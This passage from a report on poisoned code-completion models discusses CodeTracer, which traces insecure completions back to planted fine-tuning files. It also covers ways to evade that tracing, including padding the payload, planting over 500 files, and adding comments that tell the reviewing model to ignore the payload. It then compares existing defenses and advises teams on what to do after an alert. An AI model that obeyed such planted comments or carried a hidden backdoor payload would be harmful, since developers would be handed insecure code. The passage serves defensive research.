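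They then tested CodeTracer against attempts to evade it. When they padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code to lower their similarity scores, it missed 5% of the poisoned files. When they inserted comments telling the reviewing model to ignore the payload, it missed 2%. An attacker could more simply plant over 500 files, because CodeTracer would then leave some of them unexamined unless the provider raised the limit.

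CodeTracer's false positive rate rounds to zero, but it still wrongly identified between 25 and 72 clean files as poisoned in each test. In the attacks with 20 poisoned files, 56% to 78% of the files it named were clean. Discarding a few dozen clean files out of 80,000 does little harm, but accusing their owners of sabotage would be a serious mistake.

Some of the files CodeTracer identifies may contain the same vulnerability by accident. GPT-4.1 checks whether a file shows the unsafe behavior, not why someone wrote it that way. If an unpoisoned model disabled a certificate check because it had learned to do so from honest programmers' code, CodeTracer could trace the completion to their files. Gao and colleagues assume that the reported completion came from an attack, so their results don't measure how well the system distinguishes planted vulnerabilities from ordinary ones.

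The traced files could still help a person decide whether the flaw was planted. Near-identical copies with the same odd comment, all uploaded by one new account, would suggest an attack, while unrelated files written over many years would suggest a common bad habit. Even if it was an attack, the account might belong to someone whose password the attacker had stolen.

### What the comparison with existing defenses measured

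Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with the template vulnerability that existing defenses are ineffective. A language model searching for poisoned code missed 62% to 89% of cases, depending on the attack. Two clustering methods, which group files by the model's internal representations to try to separate out the poisoned ones, missed 55% to 91%. CodeQL missed 47% to 100%.

These figures describe training files. The paper defines its false negative rate as the share of poisoned fine-tuning examples that a method classifies as benign, and the CodeQL results fit that definition. CodeQL missed every file from COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, which hide the payload in documentation, although the detectors used by Yan and colleagues caught every insecure completion from those attacks. The comparison therefore shows that these methods are poor at cleaning a training set, but not how well they would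 screen completions.

CodeTracer also had an advantage over the other methods because it started from a completion already known to be malicious. It could search for one particular behavior, while a scanner that cleans a training set in advance has to consider every kind of vulnerability. But CodeTracer cannot replace such a scanner, because somebody first has to notice a malicious completion, and a payload disguised well enough to get past the scanners and the developer may never be reported.

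An attacker could also fabricate a report to make the provider discard a competitor's files, so Gao and colleagues recommend having a person review reports. The provider could rerun the reported prompt to check that its model writes the payload, but a carefully chosen prompt can lead even a clean model to write insecure code. CodeTracer also assumes that the pre-trained model was clean, so it could not find poisoned files used in pre-training.

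### After an alert, without the training data

A team that uses someone else's model cannot trace a payload to its source, but it can repair the code whatever the cause. It should then search the rest of its project for the same weakness, since developers may have accepted similar completions before the alert. If the code was disguised, the team should search for both the disguised form and the usual one, because a search for the usual form alone will miss other disguised copies.

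The evidence is easiest to save immediately after the alert. A useful record contains the completion, the exact model version, the sampling settings and the full code prompt, including any context the editor added. With this record, the team can repeat the request, vary the context and give the same prompt to another model. If several independent models make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be an ordinary bad coding habit than poisoning. The seller would need the same record to trace the completion. The team may be unable to collect all of it, because some tools don't reveal the prompt and a provider can replace the model at any time.

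It also helps to know how the model behaved before the alert. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks after every change of model. They found that GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses they examined most closely. A team could run a fixed set of prompts from its own work on each new version and record how often each weakness appears. A planted payload would show up only if one of the prompts contained the trigger, but the team could use the record to tell whether a weakness is normal for that model.

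Reducing ordinary vulnerabilities makes the remaining alerts more informative, because it lowers $f$ in the formula above. *SecureForge* automatically improves the standing instructions given to a model, and only needs to send prompts and read the answers. It reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48% without making the code fail more tests. The method targets accidental flaws, so this figure doesn't show how a poisoned model would respond.

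A team can also train an open-weight model further on secure code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues reduced the total severity of weaknesses this way by 76% to 83% on average, depending on the model. However, they trained on secure solutions to the same ten scenarios they used in the test, so the improvement on new tasks could be much smaller. Some of the repairs also introduced new weaknesses. In an experiment described earlier, further training on clean data weakened a planted behavior, but only gradually. A team that doesn't know the trigger would have no reliable way to tell when the behavior was gone.
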